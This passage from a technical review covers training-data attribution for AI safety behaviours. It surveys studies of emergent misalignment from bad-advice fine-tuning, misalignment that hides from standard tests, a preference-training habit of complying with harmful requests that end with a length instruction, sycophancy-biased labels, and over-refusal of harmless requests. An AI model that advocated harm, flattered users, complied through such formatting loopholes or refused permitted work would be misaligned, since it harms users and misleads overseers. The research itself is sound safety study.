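Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss, this method reproduces the ordinary influence function. The noisy steps move the parameters far in flat directions and only a little in steep ones, so the covariance of the sampled parameters is proportional to H⁻¹. Small moves change f and L(z) in proportion to their gradients, so the covariance between f and L(z) is proportional to ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). Where the loss has a less regular shape, the samples also reflect features that the curvature matrix doesn't capture.

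Outliers can still dominate, because an example whose loss varies a lot tends to have large covariances with everything. Kreer and colleagues therefore also use the correlation, which divides the covariance by the two standard deviations. In the bowl-shaped case, the correlation is the same cosine that ℓ-relative influence measures, so it discards magnitude too.

Kreer and colleagues checked the method by retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier on many random subsets of its data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. The Bayesian scores did about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. The Bayesian scores were slightly ahead of EK-FAC on smaller data sets and slightly behind on larger ones, though the gap on larger ones was within the margin of error. When they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores did worse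 than EK-FAC. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well in language models, where the best settings for the noise and the pull toward the starting point are still unclear.

The speed comparison depends on the model and the number of scores. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier. On the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, but that test scored only 400 training sequences for 18 queries. EK-FAC needs a large fixed amount of computation, which matters less as the number of scores grows, while each Bayesian sample requires running the model on every example scored. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the accuracy of the scores was not checked on them.

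## Which examples make a model's values worse?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also began to advocate harming people in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers soon produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports.

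A common explanation is that the model already has something like a harmful persona from earlier training, and strengthening it is an easy way to fit the bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found an internal feature of this kind that became active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the model still gave no misaligned answers in tests.

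Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for attribution because researchers know which data set changed the model's behavior. It was less clear whether every bad example in the set contributes equally.

### Some bad advice matters more

Paulo and colleagues used three data sets, each with 6,000 pieces of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They trained on 5,900 examples from each and kept 100 for testing. They fine-tuned their main model, OLMo 3 7B, with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then scored every example with the judge-weighted behavior function described earlier, removed part of the data and fine-tuned again. They trained 12 models for each condition, one for each combination of four random starting points and three data orderings. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge scored it below 3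 on the 0-to-9 scale.

Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95 percent of the model's answers as aligned. The table gives approximate results after fine-tuning on career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a request or answer is, without using the internals of the model being trained.

| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
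| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | 45% |
| 20% WildGuard rated least harmful | 47% |

Removing examples at random barely changed the rate, but removing them by influence score lowered it by about 5 points or raised it by almost 10. The results were nearly the same when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples so that every model received the same number of updates.

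Models trained only on the low-scoring examples still became misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. The misalignment rate ranged from 20 to 60 percent, depending on which 5 percent was used.

Training once on 1 percent of the data had little effect, but at 16 examples per update this took only four updates, all while the learning rate was still warming up. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of updates in training on the full dataset, the most influential 1 percent produced most of the full dataset's effect, and the least influential 1 percent produced almost none.

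The team also tested whether these results came from a few strong examples, a few weak ones and a large uniform middle. They sorted the data by influence, cut it into ten equal groups and trained a model on each group separately. The most influential group gave a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points below. Between these two groups, the rate mostly fell as influence fell, with some exceptions. Influence is therefore graded across the whole data set, and many different subsets are enough to misalign the model. No handful of examples dominates, unlike in the Mexican microcredit study, where one household decided the sign of the result.

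### What the influential examples have in common

The most influential career advice tends to be confident and plainly wrong. One answer tells a digital strategist to avoid courses and post on social media at random. Another tells someone returning to work after three years to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential answers include one suggesting a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for advanced training. But they also include one telling a would-be urban farmer not to bother with formal education, which resembles some of the most influential advice.

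Paulo and colleagues asked a language model to rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence score. An example's training loss and length barely predicted its influence. The influential examples are therefore not just the badly fitted outliers that dominate other rankings, perhaps partly because they mostly used cosine scores, which ignore gradient size.

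WildGuard correctly labeled the bad advice as harmful, so the comparison ranked the examples by WildGuard's confidence. That ranking was somewhat informative, but usually less so than the influence scores. The team also tested a mix of bad career advice and an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. WildGuard's top 20 percent included more bad advice than EK-FAC's, but removing EK-FAC's top 20 percent left slightly less misalignment.

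The classifier works better when someone can remove all the bad data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
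| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge did best because it found nearly all the bad examples. Activation similarity removed fewer financial examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so it also matters which bad examples remain, not only how many.

### Do models agree about which examples matter?

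Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned when trained on the same data, and in each, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. However, the examples in those fifths differed from model to model.

The rank correlation between the scores from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice. For career and education advice it was lower, and negative for some pairs of models.

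Correlations between estimated scores could be low because the estimates are wrong in different ways for different models. Retraining is better evidence, and it gave a similar result. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores usually worked, but not as well as filtering by OLMo's own. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more. Within Qwen 2.5, the scores from the 14-billion-parameter model worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model, but produced only half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did.

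This is inconvenient, because using a small model to vet the data for a large one would save compute. It also means that an example's influence depends on the model as well as the text. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* offers a possible reason, arguing that the effect of harmful examples depends on how the data set is structured and how difficult the task is for the particular model. Paulo and colleagues found that training on only the least influential fifth of the advice also taught the narrow task less well, lowering the rate of bad advice on the training topic from about 95 to just under 80 percent. Some examples may therefore cause more misalignment in a model just because that model learns more from them.

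### Why removing the worst examples does so little

Removing the top 20 percent of 5,900 examples leaves 4,720, which is 16 times the 295 that can produce the full effect. The remaining examples have much the same effect on the model, so removing a fifth of the data could not remove the misalignment, however the examples were ranked. This resembles the masking between similar examples, but it extends across the entire data set.

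Removing the least influential fifth raised the rate, whereas redundancy alone would predict no change from removing any fifth. This is probably because fine-tuning follows the average gradient of the data, so the mix of examples matters more than their number. Random removal leaves the mix unchanged. Removing the most influential examples makes the remaining advice milder on average, while removing the least influential makes it worse. This would also explain why adding more data to the most influential 5 percent lowered the rate.

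*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) shows that deletion can achieve little even when the bad examples are already known. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations, then either deleted a random share of the bad examples or replaced their answers with correct ones. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers over three training runs.

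| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

With only three runs per condition, the difference at 10 percent could be due to chance, but the differences at 25 and 50 percent are clearer. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them didn't help (29.6 percent), so new wording alone is not enough.

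Correction does more than dilute the bad advice. Deleting half of the bad examples leaves them as 33 percent of the training data, while correcting a quarter leaves them as 37.5 percent, yet correction gives the lower rate, 19.5 percent compared with 26.3 percent. The correct answers must be counteracting the remaining bad advice. They don't all have to answer the original questions. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1 percent.

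As with near-duplicates, a small removal effect doesn't show that the examples had little influence on the model. An influence score is meant to estimate the effect of deletion, so it may also be a poor guide to which examples are most worth correcting. When Epifano corrected 685 examples chosen by a language model that rated harmfulness, the rate was 22.3 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for 685 chosen by attribution. The difference arose partly because 159 of the examples chosen by attribution were ordinary conversations.

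Milder values may not come from any particular examples. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and studied traits such as a liberal lean, presenting both sides of every question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most traits, removing the 10 or 25 percent of documents ranked highest by any of several attribution methods worked no better than removing documents at random. Refusal was the main exception. Training on coding problems alone also brought out the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these traits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-style data brings out all of them.

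Examples that look fine can also make a model's values worse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a student model that learns from a misaligned teacher's assessment of the student's own answers. Before each update, a judge removed the openly misaligned answers, which were about 15 to 20 percent of the total. After three passes, a Llama student's misalignment rate was 39.6 percent with this filter and 39.3 percent without it. The results for Qwen and OLMo were just as close.

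Even if the measured rate falls clearly, the model may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* reports that diluting the bad data with benign data can leave a model that passes standard tests but becomes broadly misaligned again when a prompt resembles the bad data. The rates above would reveal this only if the test questions happened to resemble that data too.

### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

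All these scores depend on the choice of behavior function. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model was asked how to get revenge. It recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy concerns and freedom-of-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable parts. When the behavior function was the log-probability of this answer, the most influential topics included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With a behavior function for the concept "evil", they included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

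If v is the concept's direction and a(x) the activations at one layer, the concept version is

f(x) = v · a(x)

The words of the test answer then matter only through how the parameters affect the activations on that input. Kowal and colleagues also show how cheaper methods follow from this one by successive approximations:

1. Replace the curvature matrix with the identity. The score becomes a product of v, the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activations, and a matrix that links the test input to the training input.
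2. Replace that matrix with the identity too. The test input drops out, leaving the dot product of v and the activation gradient.
3. Replace the gradient with the activations on the training answer minus those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is called projection difference.
4. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves v · a(x) for the training example. This is the vector filter, the fast method mentioned earlier.

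Because of the last step, the vector filter can give a high score to an example that matches what the model would have produced anyway, even though training on such an example changes the model little.

They tested these methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four data sets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each data set was benign. For Qwen and the trait "evil", removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest gave the best results on all four. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics data.

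Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. Kowal and colleagues take this as evidence that a small fraction of the data can dominate. But half of the full set was benign, so a good selection would remove most of the benign examples as well as pick the worst of the bad ones. The bad-advice experiments separate these two effects better because every example in them was bad.

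The ordinary influence function in this comparison was also weaker than it could have been, because it used the gradients of the most "evil" answers, whereas Paulo and colleagues' version contrasts good answers with bad ones. Some of Concept Influence's advantage may come from removing the generic part of the query, which a contrast also does. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-Guide*, also found standard influence functions ineffective at locating the training records behind toxic language, and scored individual tokens instead.

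On real data, the simplest method did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same ability score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

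The methods that take little compute need only the original model, so a developer can use them before any fine-tuning. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) similarly aims to predict from the data whether training will cause misalignment, and then to remove the examples responsible. In one automated audit of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on ordinary chat data, this filtering was only slightly better than no filtering. Misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filtering, 0.13 without it, and 0.21 when a random half of the data was removed.

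### A harmful habit from preference data

The bad-advice data sets were deliberately written to be bad. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri report a case that nobody had planned. OLMo 2 7B learned a harmful behavior during DPO, the preference training described earlier. Before DPO, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the original request, but it complied 95 percent of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words". Other formatting instructions had similar effects.

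To trace the habit, they built a probe, a direction in the activations that stands for the change in behavior:

1. Generate 8,000 harmful requests and keep the 150 on which only the DPO model complies, and only when the request includes a formatting instruction.
2. Feed both models' answers to the model from before DPO, and average its activations over each answer.
3. Subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and average the differences over the 150 requests.
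4. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
5. Rank the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

Adding the probe direction to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction but not with those that had none, so the direction seems to capture this habit. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, so the data set reinforced both compliance and refusal.

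Xiao and Aranguri edited the data, repeated DPO and measured harmful answers to 120 real user requests that they had not used to build the probe. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, 8 percent of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 percent. Removing pairs ranked by a language-model judge or by LESS, the gradient-based method, cut the rate less, though both methods did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. Scoring the data on one graphics processor took about 12 hours with the probe and 128 with LESS. Removing pairs didn't noticeably harm the model's mathematics or instruction following, but it slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

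Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs cut the rate by 78 percent. The DPO loss may explain why a swap can do more than a removal. Removing a pair with margin m takes away a push of size σ(−m). Swapping it also adds a push of size σ(m) in the opposite direction, so the total change is always 1. A swap therefore changes the gradient twice as much as a removal at the start of training, when m is 0, and about eight times as much when m is 2. This is only the immediate effect on the gradient, and swapping did not beat removal with smaller numbers of pairs.

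The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from dropping every pair with an answer from any of four language models. Twenty models had written the answers, and these four had unusually large shares of highly ranked ones. However, this probably removed much more data than the other interventions did, about 37 percent if all 20 models contributed equally. The choice of models is also uncertain, because each of the four ranking methods Xiao and Aranguri tried picked a different set.

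Removal worked far better here than it did for bad advice, where deleting a fifth of the data lowered the rate by only about a ninth. This is probably because OLMo 2's preference data still contained many pairs that favored refusal after the filtering, whereas the remaining advice data was all bad.

Other models may have the same habit. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on two public preference data sets, one with about 260,000 pairs, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

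### Biased human preferences

Preference labels can also teach bad values when the people who supply them share a bias, such as favoring long answers or flattery. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions can find such labels. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on 15,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic. In one version they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer answers, and in another, 4.17 percent to favor sycophantic ones.

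Their behavior function was the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. A training label is suspect if giving it more weight would raise this loss. To find length bias, they used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and to find sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective.

The influence scores had an AUROC of 0.8 for detecting length-biased labels and 0.711 for sycophancy-biased ones. Methods that looked for unusual or uncertain examples reached only about 0.6. A biased label may not look like an outlier, because preferring the longer of two reasonable answers is ordinary. The scores also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms. But correct labels outnumbered flipped ones by about 14 to 1 in the length test, so a long list of suspected labels would still contain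 many correct ones.

Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels, without flipping any. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect comparisons mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 mislabeled.

The method depends heavily on the trusted set. Fifty comparisons were enough if they matched the bias in question, but the AUROC fell to 0.62 when the set came from a different collection of preferences. The person who assembles the trusted set decides what counts as a bias. If that set favored long answers, the same calculation would flag labels favoring short ones.

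## Which examples make a model refuse or abstain?

A model can decline a request in three different situations. In a safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request that it could have fulfilled. In an abstention, it declines a question that has no reliable answer, for example because the question rests on a false premise. In an over-refusal, it declines a harmless request that sounds harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. All three responses can begin with "I cannot", so a behavior function based on the log-probability of such words can increase with any of them.

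### Three behaviors, one behavior function

Refusals of unsafe requests and of unanswerable ones also overlap inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. Each set has a request the model should refuse as unsafe, one it can't answer because the subject doesn't exist, and an acceptable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the declined prompts and their acceptable versions to get a direction. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

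Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found lower cosines of 0.25 to 0.68, perhaps because their prompts came from unrelated data sets. They derived the abstention direction entirely from harmless questions, but when they subtracted it from the activations, three models that had refused nearly every harmful prompt stopped refusing 72 to 100 percent of them.

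Over-refusal fits the pattern less well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a cosine of only 0.41 between the over-refusal and safety-refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The over-refusal direction also changed with the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis.

The overlap is also large in gradients, which influence scores use instead of activations. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. The gradients for toxic prompts and for harmless ones that sounded toxic stayed similar throughout training, and refusals of both rose together. After training, the two larger models refused over 90 percent of the toxic prompts and over 20 percent of the harmless ones. Ranking training examples by their influence on safety refusal will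 therefore probably pick out examples that also cause over-refusal. Subtracting the log-probability of refusing harmless lookalikes should help, in the same way as the grammar margin described earlier.

The target answers can also mix behaviors. To study safety refusal, Luo and colleagues paired a request for attack code with an answer in which the model declines because it lacks "the specific data or framework required". This answer is worded as an abstention, so their behavior function for safety refusal also measures some abstention.

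### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

Most of Luo and colleagues' work concerns abstention. They fine-tuned four base models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on the same 64,000 instruction examples. Using EK-FAC and the 300 target queries described earlier, they scored each example for its effect on abstention. They then took 1,600 examples, 2.5 percent of the data, from each end of the ranking. The top group should strengthen abstention and the bottom group should weaken it. They changed each group in four ways:

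- Deletion removes the examples.
- Upweighting doubles their weight in the loss.
- Aligned rewriting keeps each prompt but replaces its answer with one of 80 abstaining templates.
- Opposed rewriting replaces the answer with one of 20 compliant templates, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. They did the same with random groups of 1,600.

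Deletion and upweighting had weak effects that varied during training and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Changing the weight or the number of examples (800 or 3,200) did not make them consistent. Rewriting moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and its effect grew with the number of examples. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after aligned rewriting.

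| Model | No change | Random group | Top group | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Some of the new abstentions were mistakes. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77 percent to 71 and 68 percent for the two groups, compared with 73 percent for the random group. The models still abstained selectively, with the largest gains on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the target queries. For questions that left out necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often produced smaller gains than rewriting random ones.

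### What the ranking selected

One example from the top group asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer abstains, explaining that a fictional character doesn't have one. An example from the bottom group asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer compares them even though the question allows for abstaining.

This seems to hold more widely. Luo and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Both groups lay further along it than the average training example, though neither contained the most extreme examples. When they selected those instead, opposed rewriting worked about as well, but aligned rewriting had much less effect, probably because many of the examples already had abstaining answers.

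For OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the size of the influence score, ignoring its sign, worked about as well as the signed ranking for aligned rewriting. Selecting examples by TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient size or training loss mostly gave results closer to random selection, so the useful examples are not just those with the largest losses or gradients.

The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5 percent of their top groups and 49.5 percent of their bottom groups, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. The ranking from OLMo2-1B also worked on the three other models, generally much better than random selection. These results are more encouraging than those for bad advice, where the examples that mattered differed more between models.

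### Why rewriting can work when deletion doesn't

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find good places to intervene even though they don't reliably predict the effect of reweighting. Linear regression suggests how both could be true. Let c be the cross-leverage between a training example and a query. If the example has low leverage and a residual of e, then

deleting it changes the query's prediction by about −ce

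changing its label by Δ changes the query's prediction by cΔ

With a residual of 0.1 and a label change of 2, relabeling moves the prediction 20 times as far as deletion does. The influence score is proportional to ce, so a large score of either sign tends to mean a large c. That would explain why both ends of the ranking were good places to rewrite, and why the sign mattered so little. (It is only an analogy, since rewriting replaces a whole text and not a single number.)

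On this account, the scores predict something other than the effect of rewriting. To first order, the effect of a rewrite is the influence of the new example minus that of the old one. Luo and colleagues calculated this difference with the trained model held fixed. Abstaining answers raised the scores in both groups and changed the bottom group's from negative to positive. They did not use this difference to select examples, though doing so would have tested more directly whether influence predicts the effect of rewriting.

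The weak results for reweighting are also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues checked the direction of each change and compared it with random groups, but did not check whether its size matched the sum of the scores. If the predicted change was small, ordinary variation between runs could hide it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), three runs of the same fine-tuning with different random seeds differed in how often the model complied with harmful requests by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. Keeping the data order fixed, as Luo and colleagues did, removes only some of this variation.

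Redundancy may also matter, as it did for harmful advice, because deleting 2.5 percent of the data leaves many similar examples. Ordinary examples also affect refusal, so the rest of the data can weaken the effect of a group of influential refusals. In the same fine-tuning study, training on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 runs across seven chat models.

### Is the rewriting just new training data?

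Rewriting 2.5 percent of the data adds 1,600 abstaining answers, which might work no matter which examples are rewritten. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusals made up twice that share, about 5 percent of the fine-tuning data. That was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

The random groups received the same number of new answers from the same templates, but they raised abstention by at most 5.5 percentage points, compared with 7.4 to 20.8 for the influence-selected groups. So the new answers alone can't explain the larger increases, and it matters which prompts they are paired with.

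The comparison with random groups doesn't show that influence scores are needed to find those prompts. Most random training prompts are presumably ordinary tasks, and a model that learns to abstain on those may learn little about unanswerable questions. Any set of questions resembling the target queries might have worked as well. Selecting examples by their activations comes closest to testing this, but many of the selected examples already abstained, so there was little to rewrite. A better control would use questions that a reader judged unanswerable but whose original answers did not abstain.

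### Safety refusal and its cost

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for safety refusal on OLMo2-7B, with 300 harmful prompts as target queries and 100 templates that cite safety rules. The table gives scores in percent, and higher is better. HarmBench and the harmful half of WildJailbreak test responses to harmful requests. XSTest contrasts harmless requests that sound dangerous with requests that are dangerous.

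| Change | Group | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.1 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Refusing answers | Top | 85.9 | 88.0 | 25.2 |
| | Bottom | 83.8 | 83.1 | 36.8 |
| | Random | 84.4 | 79.5 | 50.4 |
| Compliant answers | Top | 41.6 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| | Bottom | 58.4 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| | Random | 63.1 | 34.6 | 44.4 |
| Deletion | Top | 82.5 | 78.4 | 47.2 |
| | Bottom | 82.5 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
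| | Random | 80.6 | 76.3 | 60.0 |
| Double weight | Top | 81.6 | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| | Bottom | 86.3 | 78.4 | 54.4 |
| | Random | 85.3 | 79.3 | 52.4 |

Deletion and upweighting again barely changed the two safety scores. Replacing the answers to random prompts with compliant ones lowered the WildJailbreak score almost as much as doing so for the top influence group, and lowered the HarmBench score about half as much. Much of the damage therefore came from the new answers themselves, which weakens the case for influence-guided selection here. Selection mattered more for strengthening refusal, though the gain on HarmBench was under 2 points.

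Rewriting the answers in the top group as refusals halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues interpret this drop as over-refusal and attribute it to their broad set of target queries, but how much over-refusal increased is uncertain. Rewriting answers in the same group as compliant should reduce over-refusal, yet it lowered the score to exactly the same value, so the score can't be measuring over-refusal alone. A score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts also rose from 64.4 to 76.4 percent after the refusal rewriting, which doesn't fit a simple increase in over-refusal.

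Luo and colleagues' templates may have caused some of the over-refusal, whichever prompts they were paired with, because they were stock refusals that could not name the specific request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful prompts with answers in different forms. When the answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, the model complied with 39 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. It complied with 71 percent when the answers gave only the reason, and with 80 percent when the reason named the specific request. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2 and 6 percent on both of their safety tests.

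### Attributing a refusal policy

Instead of attributing a log-probability, Habibi and colleagues attribute the coefficients of a small regression that stands in for the model's refusal policy. Their method, Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution, works as follows:

1. Run several thousand evaluation prompts through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and record 75 interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder. These are features whose average activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts.
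2. Predict the log-probability of "I can't" from these features with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
3. Take one gradient step on a training pair and measure how the features and the log-probabilities change on every evaluation prompt.
4. Calculate how those changes would alter the regression's coefficients.

If X holds the features, Y the log-probabilities and W the coefficients, then W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with λ set to 5. The change in W is approximately

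ΔW = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ [ΔXᵀ(Y − XW) + Xᵀ(ΔY − ΔX W)]

A training pair can therefore change the policy through how the model represents prompts (ΔX) or through how likely it is to refuse them (ΔY). The pair's score is the dot product of ΔW and W. A positive score means the pair pushes the coefficients further in their present directions. This doesn't necessarily mean more refusal, because most of the large coefficients predict compliance.

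Habibi and colleagues scored 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones. One feature, which responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, predicted compliance, with a coefficient of −3.14. This coefficient reflected a real gap in the model's safety training. The model refused 32 percent of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most, below its baseline of 42.9 percent. All 200 examples moved the coefficient toward refusal. The refusals moved it further, mostly by raising the log-probability of refusing rather than changing the feature's activation.

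Single pairs also had side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as one would hope, but it also strengthened refusal's link to ethnic stereotyping and weakened its link to requests for copyright permission.

These are effects on the regression, which only roughly approximates the model. On harmful prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 67.3 percent accuracy, compared with 62.6 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the figures were 69.6 and 68.0 percent.

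Ridge regression also has leverage points, which here are evaluation prompts rather than training examples. If a feature is active on only a few prompts, those prompts largely determine its coefficient, though the penalty limits this. The formula for ΔW includes the residuals Y − XW, so prompts that the regression fits badly have more influence on it. A few unusual evaluation prompts could therefore change the ranking of all the training pairs.

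The regression shows signs of such sensitivity. When Habibi and colleagues fitted it to different samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, any two samples shared only two to four of their five largest coefficients. In the main fit on harmful prompts, the largest coefficient belonged to a vague feature for general requests. It predicted refusal, although the feature's correlation with refusal was negative (−0.21). Habibi and colleagues call this an artifact of the penalty, but the feature still gets the most weight in every pair's score. The classical deletion diagnostics would take little compute here, since the regression has only 75 coefficients.

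The researchers also used the scores to clean the data. Two reviewers examined suspect refusals, and the team removed the 34 whose main effects were on irrelevant features or in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on the remaining 166 pairs gave 84.0 percent accuracy on 200 prompts, compared with 79.5 percent for all 200 pairs and 85.0 percent for the model before fine-tuning. The 4.5-point gain amounts to nine prompts and comes from one training run. Removing any 34 refusals would also have made the model refuse less, and the team did not test removing 34 at random for comparison.

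### Refusal triggers

A harmful training prompt usually contains harmless parts, and a model that learns to refuse the prompt may learn to refuse those parts too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to this. In one example, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, leaving a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. The paper calls what remains a refusal trigger.

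A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6 percent of these triggers. After fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and harmless instructions, it refused 71.4 percent. As GPT-4o reworded the triggers to be less similar to the originals, the rate fell to 70.6, 64.3 and then 45.4 percent. In a related model, the ordinary queries it refused also had activations closer to those of the triggers than the queries it answered did.

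Similarity to a harmful prompt can't fully explain the refusals, because a refusal rate of 45.4 percent is still far above the starting rate of 2 percent. When the harmless part of the data consisted of about 22,000 Alpaca instructions, the model refused 95.8 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, which bear little resemblance to harmful prompts.

Xue and colleagues then replaced the Alpaca instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The table gives percentages for the Llama 3 model, with refusals detected by keywords.

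| Measure | Before | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, ordinary queries (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refusals, mathematics problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refusals, hard harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

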